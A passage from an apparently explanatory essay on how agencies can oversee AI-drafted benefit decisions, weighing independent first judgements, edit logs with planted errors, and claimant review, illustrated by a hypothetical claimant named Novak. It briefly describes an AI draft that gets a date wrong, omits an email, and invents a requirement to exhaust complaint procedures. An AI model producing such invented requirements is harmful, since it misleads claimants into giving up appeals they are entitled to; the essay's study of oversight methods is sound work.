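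**An independent first judgement.** The official reads the file and records an outcome and the main reason before opening the draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes works this way, using AI to write a ruling only after he has decided the case, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). In Novak's case, reading the file and deciding would take 35 minutes, and reading the draft and checking its dates would take another 9, for a total of 44. That is nearly as fast as a full check of the draft, and the official would come across the email before anything had suggested that the claim was weak. Green and Chen's experiments with scores also support deciding first. The main obstacle is that this method saves only a quarter of the time, so an agency that has promised to save 75 percent will be reluctant to require it.

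**Edit logs.** A log can record both the changes to a draft and which pages of the file the official opened. If nobody opened page 31 of Novak's file, the agency knows that nobody checked the email, but if somebody did, it knows only that the page was on the screen. Logs are also easy to misread. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that clinicians in a New York health system used 19.4 percent of drafts, which could reflect careful selection or lack of interest. Logs are most useful when combined with planted errors, because the agency then knows what the official should have changed.

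The claimant can also catch mistakes, and her attention has not been dulled by reviewing a hundred correct drafts. In California, the notice explaining a food-stamp decision is often the only visible justification for it, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). A draft that sets out its facts and reasons in full gives the claimant more to challenge than a short standard letter does. Novak would notice the wrong leaving date at once, and the missing email if the notice listed the documents the decision relied on. She would be much less likely to spot the invented requirement to exhaust every complaint procedure, which might lead her not to appeal.
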